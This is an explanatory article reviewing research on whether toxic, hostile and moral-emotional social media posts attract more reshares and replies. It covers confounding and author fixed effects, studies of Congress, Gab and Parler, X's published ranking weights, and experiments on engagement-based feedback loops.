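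The evidence that toxicity doesn't amplify participation is fairly weak. If toxicity doubled both the number of people and the number of comments, the number of people per comment would not change. The data also exclude people who read a toxic conversation and decided not to join.

### Comparing posts by the same author

Researchers usually deal with confounders by fitting a regression model for counts. This estimates how many more reshares toxic posts get than civil posts with similar features. With a separate baseline for every author, the model is

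log E[Rᵢⱼ] = αⱼ + βTᵢⱼ + γXᵢⱼ.

Rᵢⱼ is the number of reshares of post i by author j, and E[Rᵢⱼ] is the number the model predicts. The baseline αⱼ accounts for everything about the author that stays the same, such as fame or a loyal following. Tᵢⱼ is 1 if the post is toxic and 0 if it is civil. Xᵢⱼ is a feature of the post, such as its length, and γ measures how much it matters. A real model has several such terms, including ones for topic and time of day.

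Because the model uses a logarithm, a toxic post should get e^β times as many reshares as a civil post by the same author with the same features. If β is 0, toxicity makes no difference. In the two-author example, α is log 40 for A and log 2 for B, and the model correctly gives β = 0. With one shared baseline, it would give β = 0.88, because e^0.88 is about 2.4, which is the misleading ratio of 36.5 to 15.1. Researchers often use a negative binomial version because reshare counts vary much more than the simplest model for counts allows.

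These separate baselines are called author fixed effects, and they make the regression compare each author's toxic posts with the same author's civil ones. Many studies instead use one baseline for all authors and add measured characteristics of the author, such as follower count, to the X terms. This adjusts only for what the researchers measured, and how funny an author is, for example, is hard to measure.

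Author fixed effects don't control for things that change over time within an account. An account may be toxic mainly when it writes about elections, which is also when its followers are most active. It may also gain followers and become more toxic over the same months. In addition, the estimate of β describes only authors who write both toxic and civil posts, because those who write only one kind don't contribute to it.

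Comparing messages by the same author can also mislead if popularity changes how people write. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) examines this using 110 million messages from Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Users' comments tended to be more toxic in weeks and months when those comments got more upvotes, but there was no such link over quarters or half-years. For posts, upvotes and toxicity were unrelated over all of these periods. Users who got more upvotes on hateful posts were slightly less likely than others to make their next post toxic. Approval may therefore affect comments in the short term, but there is little sign that it made posts more toxic.

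### What remains after adjustment

The influencer study comes closest to the within-author comparison described above. Sprejer and colleagues gave each account its own baseline and split toxicity into the account's average and each post's distance from that average. They also adjusted for the account's follower count on the previous day and for the post's topic, length, format and time.

A post that was one standard deviation more toxic than its author's average got 13% more engagement. An account whose average toxicity was one standard deviation higher than other accounts' got 53% more. Much of the apparent advantage of toxicity therefore reflected differences between accounts, but some remained among posts by the same author. Within a typical account, one standard deviation was roughly 0.2 on Perspective's scale. If each additional standard deviation raises engagement by the same 13%, a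 post from that account with a score of 0.8 would get about 44% more engagement than one with a score of 0.2, since the scores are three standard deviations apart and 1.13³ is about 1.44.

This is good evidence that toxicity, or something closely tied to it, helped these accounts' posts. However, people who follow radical-right influencers presumably like attacks on opponents more than most readers do. The study adjusted for the hour and day of the week but not for the date. Posting surged around the US presidential debate of 29 September 2020 and the election on 3 November, and if both anger and readership rose on those days, the 13% would be too high. The adjustment for topic would remove only part of this error. Retweets made up 82% of the engagement, so the result is stronger evidence about reshares than about replies.

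Zhang and Horvát (2024), in *The Unwanted Dissemination of Science*, studied tweets that linked to widely discussed academic articles between January 2016 and October 2018. Offensive tweets got 22.4% fewer retweets than others in a regression that covered 295,078 tweets and adjusted for followers, hashtags and whether the tweet's sentiment was positive or negative.

This penalty varied by subject, working out at 32% for offensive tweets about science itself but only 9% for political ones. For tweets about race or religion, the difference between offensive and inoffensive ones was not statistically significant. Readers may be more willing to pass on insults in a political argument than insults attached to a medical paper.

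The analysis had no author fixed effects, so the offensive tweets may have come from people whose tweets about research rarely got shared, whatever their tone. The classifier also counted swearing as offensive, and some of the tweets only swore in surprise at a finding. These may get few retweets because they add little to the link, not because readers dislike hostility.

Zhang and Horvát also found that offensive tweets reached their 25th retweet 87% sooner. This result is much less certain, because only 54 offensive tweets got that many retweets. It also excludes tweets that never reached 25 retweets, so it doesn't show that a typical offensive tweet spreads quickly.

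The largest adjusted difference comes from *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media*, by Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel. They collected the retweets of 991 hateful and 24,228 normal English-language tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled for a study published in 2018. Based on the paper's totals, hateful tweets averaged 21.5 retweets and normal ones 1.8, a wider gap than the one between the averages given earlier.

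The regression adjusts for the author's followers, verified status, posting rate and account age, and for the tweet's length, hashtags, mentions and media. The coefficient for hateful tweets is 1.941. Since e^1.941 is about 7, hateful tweets would have cascades about seven times as large as similar normal tweets, but the paper's text gives 8.0.

That ratio is for a tweet of average length from an average, unverified account, with no hashtags, mentions or media. The model lets the effect of hate vary with these features. The ratio falls to about 4.7 for tweets with an image, video, poll or link, which made up about three-quarters of the tweets, and is 3.5 times as high for verified authors. Another model in the same paper estimates one average effect of hate, with a coefficient of 0.284. If this is on the same logarithmic scale, hateful tweets had cascades 33% larger. Because the estimate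 can range from 33% larger to seven times as large depending on the model, the evidence for the direction of the difference is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

Neither model has author fixed effects. The researchers calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn some of their findings. But the values they report are for verified status and mentions, and for how long retweeting lasted, so we can't use them to judge how easily a confounder could explain the difference in cascade size between hateful and normal tweets. The researchers also looked up the retweets after the original labelling, so hateful tweets that Twitter had removed in the meantime would be missing.

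Comparing accounts with each other can give a different result from comparing posts by the same account. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* covers AI agents on Chirper from April 2023 to May 2024. The 9,813 agents that wrote at least one toxic post had only 0.2 standard deviations more engagement than the others, and 80% of them got slightly more engagement on their civil posts than on their toxic ones.

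The label "toxic" has the same flaw here as it did for Twitter conversations. An agent that posts often has more chances to write at least one toxic post, so the toxic group probably includes many of the most active agents. Their activity, or something that goes with it, may explain the group's higher engagement. Most toxic agents did better with their civil posts, but the other 20% did far better with their toxic ones, so an average over all toxic agents could still favour toxic posts.

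### What a randomised test of wording would add

A randomised test could separate the effect of toxic wording from the effects of confounders. A researcher would write each message in two versions, such as "The council wasted the money" and "The idiots on the council wasted the money". The same account would publish both, and each viewer would see one at random. The two groups of viewers would differ only by chance, and the topic and author would be the same. If the second version got more reshares per view, the added insult would be the cause.

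Such a test would need a platform's help, because ordinary users can't control who sees which version. If the platform showed both versions equally often, the test would measure how readers respond. If it ranked them as usual, the test would also include any effect of the wording on how many people saw each version. Reshares could carry one version to people who were supposed to see the other, so the cleanest measure would count only the first viewers' reactions.

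Even then, the result would apply only to adding an insult to a message that also works without one. Many toxic posts are little more than insults and have no civil version with the same meaning. Exposing people to insults is also an ethical problem for the researchers. A survey could avoid some of these difficulties by asking volunteers which version they would share, but people don't always do what they say they would.

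None of the studies above randomised wording, and no published test seems to have done so on a live platform and counted the reshares. The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) changed how many toxic posts users saw. Users who saw fewer toxic posts also shared fewer of them, largely because they viewed and shared less overall. This is evidence about how exposure affects users, but it doesn't show whether a toxic post would have spread less if its author had worded it politely.

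## Why people reshare and reply to hostile posts

People who reshare a post usually approve of it, while people who reply may support the author, object, or just be curious. This difference in motives is one possible reason why toxic posts got more reshares in most of the comparisons above but more replies only on some platforms. Praise from allies and complaints from opponents both raise a post's reply count, but they may have different effects on what the author writes next.

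### Approval and objection

People retweet members of their own political group much more often than members of the other, according to studies reviewed in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021). This suggests that reshares usually express approval.

People who want to criticise an offensive post in front of their followers can quote it instead of just resharing it. In Qi and colleagues' Japanese data, most quotes of ragebait and replies to it were negative. We still can't tell from this how many people objected to the posts, because a reader who shares the author's anger at a politician will also write something negative.

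In some communities, nearly all replies to a hostile post are friendly to the poster. Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, studied about a thousand hateful posts on Gab, where such posts are common. Other users often wrote approving replies and rarely objected. On X, by contrast, people often reply to posts that clash with their values.

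An insult can therefore gain a post replies but lose it reshares. Suppose 1,000 people see a post criticising a town council, and 600 of them agree with it. If the post is polite, 3% of those who agree reshare it and 1% of all viewers reply, so it gets 18 reshares and 10 replies. Now suppose the author adds an insult. Some supporters are embarrassed to pass the post on, so only 2% of them reshare it. Supporters still reply at a rate of 1%, but 5% of the 400 opponents now reply to complain, so the post gets 12 reshares and 26 replies. Researchers would disagree about whether the insult made the post more popular, depending on whether they counted reshares or replies.

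Whether an insult gets more reshares depends on the audience. If most viewers already disliked the target and enjoyed the insult, reshares would rise along with replies. This may be why posts that were more toxic did better among followers of British radical-right influencers, while offensive tweets about scientific articles got fewer retweets than inoffensive ones.

### Attacks on the other side

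Sharing an attack on political opponents also shows other people which side you are on. Rathje and colleagues tested whether such posts spread further, using 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that referred to the author's political opponents, either politicians' names or labels such as "leftist" and "far-right".

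On average, each additional word about the opposing side in a post came with 67% more shares or retweets, after adjusting for follower numbers, links, media and emotional language. The increase was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Words about the author's own side made no statistically significant difference overall.

A post can mention an opponent without attacking them, though. One of the most shared posts in the data, with 82,886 shares, announced that President Trump had been impeached. The reactions on Facebook are better evidence of hostility. Each out-group word came with more than twice as many "angry" reactions and many more "haha" reactions, so these posts seem to have provoked both anger and mockery. But Rathje and colleagues couldn't see who was reacting, so some of the anger may have come from opponents annoyed with the post's author.

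A larger study of Congress measured attacks directly. It covers 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters that members of Congress wrote between 2009 and 2022. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, the November 2025 working paper by Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues, describes the design. After the *American Political Science Review* published the study, Petrova (2026) reported on it on 4 November in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*.

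Trained researchers labelled about 43,000 of these messages by hand, and Kistner and colleagues used the labels to train classifiers for the rest. One category was attacks on the other party's politicians or policies, which didn't have to be rude. In one example, the writer complains of "more taxes, more debt, and more trouble" and calls President Biden's budget bad for America. Many of these posts are therefore hostile but not toxic.

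Kistner and colleagues compared each legislator's attacks with that legislator's other posts from the same two-year Congress, adjusting for how partisan the language was and for other purposes of the post, such as claiming credit for a law. On Twitter, attacks got 60% more likes, 80% more retweets and 79% more replies. On Facebook, they got 21% more likes, 86% more shares and 93% more comments. Likes may have risen less on Facebook because readers there could click "angry" instead. Posts about bipartisan cooperation, help for constituents or the legislator's own achievements got less engagement than usual.

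This comparison is between posts by the same member of Congress, so a member's fame and following can't explain much of the gap. They could explain more of a gap between raw averages. For example, the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame describes a study in which members' posts averaged 606 reposts if they contained personal insults and 244 if they were critical debate about policy. Part of that difference could exist because the most combative members are also the most famous.

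News events, or extra exposure from Facebook's and Twitter's ranking, could still explain some of the gap that Kistner and colleagues found.

The people who like and retweet these attacks may not be typical of the public. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* compared engagement with 6,135 tweets by US senators with the opinions of American adults. Tweets that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively, but the wider public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. Politicians who judge public opinion by retweets could therefore misread it, an error Kistner and colleagues call a "social media feedback mirage".

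Loyalty to a group can also lead people to share friendly posts about their own side. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, examined 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 partisan American accounts from 5 to 29 July 2024. In that period, a gunman shot Donald Trump, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify posts expressing hostility to the other side or solidarity with their own.

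Before the shooting, hostile posts by Republican-aligned accounts got 43% more engagement than their other posts, and posts expressing solidarity got 36% more. In the week after it, hostile posts got 20% more and solidarity posts got 53% more. Among Democratic-aligned accounts, the advantage for solidarity posts rose from 3% to 91% after Biden withdrew. The advantage for hostile posts rose from 55% to 79%, although this rise was not statistically significant. The crisis seems to have made Democrats more eager to support their own side without making them less interested in attacks on the other. Marks and colleagues combined all reactions into one count, so we can't tell whether solidarity and hostility attracted different kinds of response.

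### The dispute over moral-emotional words

Researchers have also asked whether moral anger makes people share posts, whoever the target is. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words.

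Each additional moral-emotional word came with about 20% more retweets, after adjustment for features such as the author's follower count. If the effect is the same for every word, a tweet with k of these words gets

1.20ᵏ

times as many retweets as a similar tweet with none, or about 1.7 times as many for three words. Brady and colleagues called this "moral contagion". It was stronger among people who shared the author's political leaning for gun control and climate change, which fits the idea that retweets express approval. For same-sex marriage, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

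Moral-emotional words are not always hostile. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about it were celebrating. In the tweets about climate change, only negative words made a clear difference. People seem to have shared whichever moral emotion fitted the mood of the discussion, so the 20% figure does not measure how much hostility increases retweets.

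*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) challenged the finding that tweets with more moral-emotional words get more retweets. The researchers applied the original study's method to six other sets of tweets, 380,471 in total. Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two sets, about COVID-19 and the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The effect for COVID-19 disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the same features as the original study. In tweets about the #MeToo movement, each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% fewer retweets.

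Burton and colleagues also tested a deliberately absurd rival theory, "XYZ contagion", in which the letters X, Y and Z make people retweet. A higher number of these letters predicted more retweets in four of the six datasets. In five of the six, the number of letters predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did on its own. The test was meant to show that a large set of tweets can produce a statistically significant result for almost anything, so such a result is weak evidence of a cause.

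Finally, they reran the analysis of their three largest datasets in dozens of defensible ways, for example with and without the most retweeted posts. Depending on the dataset and how the analysis was run, moral-emotional words increased retweets, reduced them or made no clear difference.

Some of the failed replications are weaker evidence against the effect than others. The datasets on Brexit and the Women's March had fewer than 6,000 tweets each, and their margins of error are wide enough to include a 12% increase per word. The dataset on the 2016 US election contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show whether moral-emotional words help a tweet become popular in the first place. The results for #MeToo and COVID-19 are harder to dismiss, because both datasets had more than 150,000 tweets.

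Tweet length may explain the result of the letter test, since longer tweets contain more of every letter and may get more retweets for other reasons. The number of moral-emotional words might also reflect length, but length alone is unlikely to explain the original result. If it did, purely moral and purely emotional words should also have predicted more retweets in the tweets about gun control, and neither did.

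Brady and Van Bavel replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). With Rathje and Globig, they repeated the original study on 849,266 tweets, fixing the analysis plan in advance to limit their freedom to choose a favourable method. Each moral-emotional word came with 15% more retweets. Across 27 studies by five independent laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, the average increase per word was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. They also found the effect when they used GPT-3.5 instead of a dictionary to identify the moral-emotional content.

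The average of the 27 studies is good evidence against the claim that the association fails on other data, although it is smaller than the original estimate and can hide topics where the association is absent or reversed. It doesn't resolve the objection about causes, because averaging the studies would not remove a confounder, such as breaking news, that affected most of them.

*Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,498 participants in total. Adding moral-emotional language to political messages made people more willing to share them. The wording therefore has some causal effect on what people say they would share, but the experiments did not count real reshares.

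Strong partisans were more willing to share the moral-emotional messages, even after the researchers accounted for how strongly they felt about the issue. When partisans shared such messages, others saw them as more committed to their own side, but also as less open-minded and less worthwhile for opponents to talk to. Sharing moral anger may therefore improve a person's standing among allies while making conversations with opponents less likely. Brief attempts to make participants think about their political identity had mixed effects, so it's less certain that group loyalty itself causes the sharing.

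### Do rewards teach people to post more hostility?

If hostile posts get more likes and reshares, people may learn to write more of them. Members of Congress are an obvious group to study because they post for years and their staff track likes and reshares. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) scored the incivility of 1.3 million tweets by members since 2009 and found that it rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and the more they got, the more uncivil tweets followed.

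However, likes can't be the whole explanation. Kistner and colleagues found that members' language also became more partisan and negative in email newsletters, which have no public like or share counts. Attacks became more common after the other party won the presidency, so politicians were partly responding to political events. *Trapped in a Vicious Cycle of Political Negativity and Incivility* (2025) reports that the cycle of engagement and further negativity appears only before elections.

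Politicians also pass up some of the engagement they could get. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the issues voters cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to discuss them. This result is about topics, so candidates could still have learned to discuss the economy in a more hostile way.

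The main evidence that ordinary users learn to express outrage from the feedback they get comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 participants supported this conclusion. People also adapted to their network's norms, and feedback affected them less in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common.

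Yang and colleagues compared hateful posts on Gab with later posts by the same users, about 1.2 million posts in total. Users who got likes or approving replies became less toxic in the short term. Those who got dislikes wrote a more hateful next post, and their posts stayed more hateful over the following three months. These results contradict the social approval theory of online hate, which holds that people post hate to win approval from like-minded users and post more of it when they get it.

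The drop in toxicity after approval may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of approval, since authors who got no response also became less toxic. Yang and colleagues started from hateful posts, which were probably more toxic than their authors' usual writing, so the posts that followed would tend to be milder whatever the response. Regression to the mean can't explain why dislikes were followed by more hate, but dislikes were rare and may have gone mainly to authors who were already in a fight.

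The studies also measured different things, outrage on Twitter and hate on Gab, and a person can learn to express more outrage without writing anything hateful. The Twitter results would also lead us to expect likes to have weak effects on Gab, because hostility is already normal there. The Parler results described earlier fall in between. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that approval teaches people to express outrage, but only weak evidence that it teaches them to express hate.

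Replies can drive people away from hateful communities. *No Love Among Haters* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) studied newcomers to 25 hateful Reddit forums, comparing those who got a reply to their first comment with similar users who did not. Those who got a reply were less likely to become active in the forum, whereas in non-hateful forums of similar size, a reply made newcomers more likely to stay. The first replies in the hateful forums were more toxic and attacked the newcomer more often, which probably explains the difference.

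## How ranking by predicted engagement can favour hostile posts

Likes, replies and reshares affect which posts other people see, because engagement-based ranking uses past reactions to predict future ones. If hostile posts provoke more of the reactions that raise a post's ranking, the feed will show them to more people, even if nobody at the company wants that. This would be an example of engagement bias, the tendency of systems that select by engagement to favour posts that provoke reactions, whatever readers think of them.

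X is the best-documented example of engagement-based ranking because it published its ranking weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in August 2026.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X assembles its default feed, "For You", separately for each user. It first gathers candidates, the posts that might appear. In its May 2026 description of the software, X names two systems that supply them: Thunder, which provides posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix, which finds posts from other accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August 2026 code, a typical request gathers a few thousand candidates.

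Phoenix then predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of about 60 actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it, copying its link or reporting it. The model learns to make these predictions from records of what users liked, shared and replied to, rather than from rules written by engineers. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X as saying in January 2026 that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature".

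Next, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wₐpₐ

Here pₐ is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action a, and wₐ is the weight for that action. Replies have a positive weight, so a post scores higher if the viewer seems likely to reply. Reports have a negative weight. The probabilities differ between viewers, so the same post can score high for one person and low for another.

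X ranks posts by score after some adjustments. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and penalises posts that are too similar to others. It then selects 50 posts, removes any that fail its visibility checks and shows 35.

Other platforms also combine several predictions into one score. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) gives the example of a man who might be more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. Which post ranks higher depends partly on how much a comment counts compared with a like.

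### The weights X has published

Twitter first published the weights it gave to likes, retweets and replies around 31 March 2023, when it released its ranking code. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a first for a major social media platform in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter soon revised the file, and in the April 2023 weights listed by the software vendor PostEverywhere, a reply was worth only 13.5 retweets.

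On 13 August 2026, X released much more of its code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reprints part of TechCrunch's report, confirms that the release included the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and Social Media Today, in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), give the same values apart from rounding. In the table, a dash means the source gives no separate weight.

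| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback except reports) | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
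| Report | −369 | −234 |

Reports now count for more relative to replies. In April 2023, a 1% chance of a report cancelled out a 27% chance of a reply, and in August 2026 it cancelled out a 47% chance.

When the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that this bonus does little for a post unless the model predicts that the viewer will reply.

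The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post. It doesn't use the number of likes or reports the post already has. After the August release, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. According to the note, which Antipov describes, the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the weight on reports must be large for them to affect the score at all.

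For the same reason, a group of users can't push a post down the ranking by reporting it together and subtracting 234 points each time. According to comments in X's code, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. Coordinated reports could still affect a post in other ways, for example through moderation.

X has changed the weights since August. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on 20 October 2026 that Musk, X's owner, had announced two more changes, which would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, by early December a like had a weight of 0.708, "not interested" had −55.72, and a report still had −234. Relative to a like, the "not interested" penalty has shrunk since August, from 86 times the weight to 79 times,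 although the penalty itself is larger.

Outsiders also can't check that the live feed uses exactly the published code, as several commenters on Slashdot objected.

### How a hostile post can outrank a civil one

Suppose a civil post and a hostile post compete for a place in someone's feed. The model gives the civil post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. For the hostile post, the chances are 6%, 4% and 0.05%. These numbers are invented, but the weights are those of August 2026:

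civil: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.077
hostile: 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.04 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.113

The hostile post ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. Its advantage comes entirely from replies, which add 0.20 to its score and 0.05 to the civil post's.

If the hostile post's chance of a report doubles to 0.1%, its score falls to about −0.004. X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero but keeps them below higher scores, so the hostile post drops to the bottom of the candidates. The two posts would tie at a report chance of about 0.066%. The hostile post ranks higher than the other at a predicted report chance of 1 in 2,000, but lower at 1 in 1,500. A small error in predicting such a rare event could therefore change the order.

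The example leaves out most of the actions that X predicts. If readers were also more likely to tap "not interested" on the hostile post, a difference of about 1 in 1,200 would erase its lead.

Viewing time could have the opposite effect. X adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second it expects the viewer to spend on it. If the model uses plain seconds, ten more seconds on the hostile post would add 0.04, more than its lead over the civil one. In 2023, Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently leaving such signals out, because people can't help staring at some posts they would never retweet.

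Hostile posts do even better if the viewer and each author follow each other. With a reply weight of 20, the civil post would score 0.227 and the hostile one 0.713, or 0.596 if its chance of being reported doubled. Under the April 2023 weights, the hostile post would also have stayed ahead after that doubling, by 0.201 to 0.148. The August 2026 weights therefore favour posts that start arguments less than the older weights did, except when the viewer and author follow each other.

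### The argument in four premises

The argument that engagement-based ranking gives hostile posts extra exposure has four premises:

1. Some viewers react more to hostile posts than to civil ones.
2. The ranking formula adds more for those reactions than it subtracts for the reports, blocks and other negative reactions that hostile posts attract.
3. A higher score brings a post more exposure.
4. The new reactions train the system, so that it ranks similar posts higher in the next round.

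The best evidence that some viewers react more to hostile posts comes from politics, where members of Congress got many more replies when they attacked the other party. Results from Weibo and from tweets about scientific articles show that this isn't true everywhere. On most platforms, ranking may already have raised the engagement counts for hostile posts, so using those counts to explain why ranking favours such posts risks circular reasoning.

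Toxic posts got more reblogs on Pleroma even without ranking, which partly answers the worry about circularity. Despite the exceptions, ranking can favour hostile posts even if only some viewers react to them more. X calculates a separate score for each viewer, so a minority who enjoy arguments can have feeds full of them while everyone else's feed stays civil. If that minority is small, hostile posts get little extra exposure overall.

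The formula's penalties are large, but according to Social Media Today they apply mainly to the viewer concerned. A post that would annoy one person can therefore still rank high for another, so the formula may still add more than it subtracts. The same article advises brands that divisive posts still get responses but are "a risky bet", because reports and blocks reduce their reach.

X's own figure also suggests that reports lower scores less than their weight implies. If L is the average predicted chance of a like, likes add 0.5L to the average post's score, while reports subtract less than 0.234L because they are over a thousand times rarer. Reports therefore cancel less than half of what likes add, even before replies are counted. But a hostile post is probably more likely than average to be reported. If its chance of a report were ten times the average, it could lose up to 2.34L and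 would need many replies to make up for it.

The formula also has no separate weight for angry replies, so a predicted angry reply raises a post's score as much as a predicted friendly one. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* found that the 2023 code gave every reply the same weight, 13.5, and concluded that Twitter amplified conflict without intending to. The reported weights for August 2026 also give one value for all replies and one for all quotes. Stanford HAI's *Your For You algorithm disagrees with you* also identifies replies as a heavily weighted signal in X's feed.

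X may be starting to deal with this. According to Mick, it now labels posts that push people to reply, and it describes the label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards those posts' ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that this is live, because one setting is missing from the public code. The label might not affect many hostile posts anyway, because an insult to a football team may get hundreds of replies without asking for any, which makes it harder to recognise as bait than "Reply if you agree".

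Researchers can't tell from the public weights alone whether X's ranking favours hostile posts. They would also need the predicted probabilities for real hostile and civil posts, which X doesn't publish.

A higher score brings more exposure almost by definition, since the score determines the order of the feed, but how much more has to be measured. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, and Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. A score matters only in comparison with the scores of the other candidates. In the example above, if the 50 best candidates all scored above 0.2, neither post would get in, so the hostile post's higher score would not change what the viewer saw.

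X's visibility checks are a bigger problem for this premise. They use labels for insults, incitement to hatred and violent speech, among other things, and are stricter for posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow. According to Mick, a post labelled as an insult aimed at people never appears in the For You feeds of non-followers, so a high score can't help it reach them. The argument therefore applies best to toxic posts that X's classifiers miss and to hostile posts that contain no rude words, such as a polite claim that the other party hates the country.

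Ranking amplifies a hostile post if the post gets more exposure than it would without ranking, whether or not it gets more than a civil post. To measure this, researchers need a baseline, such as a chronological feed, and they can obtain one only by testing real feeds.

### How reactions affect later rankings

In X's system, Phoenix uses each viewer's recent activity both to find posts to consider showing them and to predict how they will react to those posts, so a person who replies to angry posts should get more of them. The strength of this effect has to be measured.

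D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple model of such a feedback loop and tested it on people. In the model, each user sees ranked news articles about a single event from outlets across the political spectrum. The user clicks on one article and may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. With ten articles, the chance of a click on the article at position r is proportional to

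β^(10 − r) × C.

The first factor represents position. If β is greater than 1, people click more on articles near the top. C represents politics and is larger for the kinds of articles that people with the user's views tend to choose.

Each click makes the article more popular, and more popular articles move up the list. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each have their own ranking. A click adds

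(1 + ηh)(1 − λd)

to an article's popularity in a group's ranking. Here h is 1 if the user highlighted the article and 0 if not, while d is 0 in the ranking of the user's own group and 1 in the other two. The platform chooses η, the reward for highlights, and λ, the degree of personalisation. If both are 0, every click counts the same and everyone sees the same list. If η is 100 and λ is 1, a highlighted click counts 101 times as much as a plain one, and each group's ranking ignores the other groups completely.

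In May and June 2025, D'Ignazi and colleagues first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles in random order, covering immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policies. The estimate of β was 1.09, so an article at the top was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as an equally appealing one at the bottom. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with strong views also highlighted more of the articles they clicked, about 50% on the far left and 47% on the far right, compared with 30% to 40% among moderates and centrists.

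This difference gives people with strong views more influence over the ranking. With η at 100, a click by someone who highlights half the time adds 51 points on average, while a click by someone who highlights 35% of the time adds 36. Articles popular with the far left or far right therefore rise. More moderate users on the same side then see these articles first and click on them more, which pushes the articles up further even if nobody's opinions change.

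In the second experiment, 1,534 people used 24 lists that changed as participants clicked. Each list had about 253 interactions. Half the lists ranked articles by clicks alone, and the other half used full personalisation and the large reward for highlights. Under the second method, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. For right-wing users, far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

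This is good evidence that a ranking rule can shift what people read towards the extremes, but the size of the shift is uncertain because there were only three lists per topic under each method. For climate change, the overall rise in extreme clicks was not statistically significant. The experiment also changed personalisation and the reward for highlights together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. In simulations that varied them separately, both increased the reading of extreme content, but personalisation had the stronger effect. Rewarding engagement may therefore explain less of the 20% than the paper's title suggests.

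The results apply to hostile posts only by analogy. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured the political position of the outlet, not the tone of the article, and a far-left or far-right article can be polite. They also ranked articles by reactions already received, whereas X ranks posts by predicted reactions. The same loop could favour hostile posts if the people who enjoy them are also the most active users, but the experiment didn't test this. The model predicts weaker amplification where people with strong views are not much more active than others.

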